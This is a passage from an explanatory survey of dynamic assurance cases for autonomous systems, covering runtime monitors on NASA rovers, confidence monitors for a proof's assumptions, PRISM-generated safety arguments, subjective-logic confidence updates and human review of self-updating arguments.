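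A braking trigger at 2.5 would come too late, because at that rate the aircraft already uses its whole 2-metre allowance while stopping. At 2.75 it drifts about 1.8 metres, which leaves time to change the tyres. The weekly stop is necessary because pilots and networks normally brake gently, so without it the log might show no low readings only because nobody had braked hard.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy present worked examples of the method and planned to have independent engineers evaluate it in case studies. Going through the argument item by item should find more than brainstorming would, but the analyst still has to think of possibilities like the crane.

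### Dynamic assurance cases

In a dynamic assurance case, live data change how much confidence people should have in the claims. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, defines such a case by its purpose, which is for people to reassess their confidence after every change to the case and use the result to decide whether to deploy the system or keep operating it.

NASA's Ames Research Center has built much of the necessary tooling for Troupe, a fleet of rovers that map their surroundings together. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, by Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, starts from a risk model in AdvoCATE, NASA's assurance-case tool. One hazard is that a rover misjudges its own position. A filter smooths the noisy position readings, but very large errors can disrupt it, so two checks are meant to remove those errors first. The initial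 estimate was that the checks would catch 99% of them. Engineers write the requirements in restricted English, and other tools turn them into monitoring programs for the core Flight System, NASA's reusable flight software. The monitors send their results to screens on the ground.

In a test with one rover, the team left it still on a table for a minute, then moved it around and carried it off the table. The monitor for invalid positions recorded violations when the estimates became unreasonable. This is good evidence that the generated monitors run and report correctly, but it gives little support to the 99%, because a monitor cannot count the errors it misses. The data were only displayed on the screens, and Sljivo and colleagues left feeding them back into the assurance case for future work. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* outlines how AdvoCATE could use such measurements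 to revise the risk assessment.

### Confidence that a proof's assumptions still hold

Engineers can also monitor the assumptions behind a proof. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose estimating, while the system runs, how likely each assumption is to be true. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle's detector never misses an obstacle (A5) and never reports one that is not there (A6).

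The monitor needs A5 when the detector reports nothing, because the danger then is a missed obstacle, and A6 when the detector reports an obstacle. The paper's text explains this correctly, but its formula swaps the two. A monitor built from the formula would disregard missed obstacles when the detector reports nothing, which is when there might be one ahead.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, tested the idea on an underwater vehicle and on the "mountain car", a standard control problem. The combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and successfully predicted safety violations. A monitor *M* of an assumption *A* is well calibrated if *A* is true in about 90% of the cases where *M* reports 0.9. Overconfidence is the more dangerous error, so they measure it separately:

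$$\mathrm{CCE}(M, A) = \max_{p \in [0,1]} \big[\,p - \Pr(A \mid M = p)\,\big]$$

If the monitor reports a confidence of 0.9 but the assumption is true only 70% of the time when it does, this error is at least 0.2. If the error is zero or below, the confidence the monitor reports is never too high.

A combined figure can be very conservative, because the vehicle might be safe even if one of the assumptions failed. Calibration also depends on the data used, so a monitor calibrated in clear water may be overconfident in murky water.

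### An argument that PRISM regenerates

Abeywickrama and colleagues generate the argument automatically. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation rises and stops it when radiation becomes critical. They model the robot in PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Whenever an engineer saves the file of properties to check, a plug-in runs PRISM and writes a new GSN argument for AdvoCATE. Each property becomes a goal, with its formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution.

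This prevents copying errors and keeps the results current, but people still have to judge what the results mean and whether they are acceptable. Checking 11 of the robot's 17 properties gives a number with no pass mark to compare it against. For example, each move in the published model has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone, so the chance of entering one during a four-move patrol is up to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%.

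A formula can also fail to match its description. One property is described as guaranteeing that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its cautious mode. The printed formula instead requires every patrol to encounter such radiation at some point, so a single patrol without it makes the formula false. Regenerating the argument would reproduce this mistake.

The plug-in covers only the design stage. Engineers manually add the labels that would link goals to monitors, and Abeywickrama and colleagues leave to future work the tools for operation and later changes.

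### Updating confidence in service

Run-time monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a limit, as *CUBICS* (2026) points out. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn such reports into a changing level of confidence. From *r* successes and *s* failures, they calculate belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*:

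$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Herd and Heinemann's example is a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. If ten more failures in service were just added to the count, belief would fall only to 0.952, and a serious new problem would be hard to notice. They therefore add an immediate penalty for violations. In simulation, belief dropped when the detector missed cones and then recovered slowly.

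The penalty makes the figure a better alarm but less useful as a probability, because the penalty's size depends partly on a design choice. The simulation also supplied the true positions of the cones, which would not be available on a real road. Herd and Heinemann suggest raising the uncertainty when no new evidence arrives, so that old results gradually count for less.

Diemert rates confidence in claims with words such as "very high" instead of numbers, partly because people mistake a confidence of 0.96 for a failure rate. Engineers write rules for how belief in one claim affects another, and these can include live measurements. In a cruise control example, one measurement is the number of field reports in the past month that suggest interference with other systems. The top claim rates "uncertain" with nine reports but falls to "very opposed" with more than ten, and somebody then has to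 decide whether to keep the cars on the road.

The rules need testing. The measurement is a count of reports, not adjusted for fleet size, so a manufacturer that doubled its fleet might go from nine reports to 18 even though each car was as safe as before. The example's rules also keep the top claim at "uncertain" or below, even if everybody dismisses the suspected interference, so the car could never reach the "very high" rating that the example requires for deployment.

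### Who reviews an argument that updates itself?

An approver can reasonably object that no independent reviewer has examined the version of the argument now in use. The developers chose the update rules and the thresholds, and might have chosen ones that let confidence recover too easily.

One reply is to have every version reviewed. Diemert describes a rail project, safe.trAIn, in which automated tests add new evidence to the case and an independent authority assesses each version, concentrating on the latest changes. This preserves independent review, but two changes that are each harmless can be dangerous in combination, as when two edits created a bypass to the taxiing aircraft's brakes. Reviewers who concentrate on the latest changes therefore also need a machine check of the whole model.

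Another approach is to approve the reasoning in advance and let only the evidence change. In ENTRUST, a method for systems that reconfigure themselves, engineers write the argument before deployment and leave gaps for evidence. After each reconfiguration, the system runs the verification itself and fills the gaps. The approver can examine the argument's structure once, but must also trust the verification software and the models it uses.

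Herd and Heinemann expect regulators to prefer periodic summaries and audit trails to live signals. A good record would help a regulator find a bad update, though possibly only after the system had relied on it in operation.

The best safeguard seems to be a rule that automatic updates may withdraw permission to operate but never restore or extend it. An unnecessary withdrawal would delay the aircraft, but a person would have to review any recovery of confidence, in case it was mistaken, before the aircraft returned to service. This rule has exceptions, since Diemert notes that closing a hospital could do more harm than running it with an invalid assurance case. For the taxiing aircraft, a withdrawal should normally take effect before the next taxi, so that it does not stop the aircraft halfway across an active runway.
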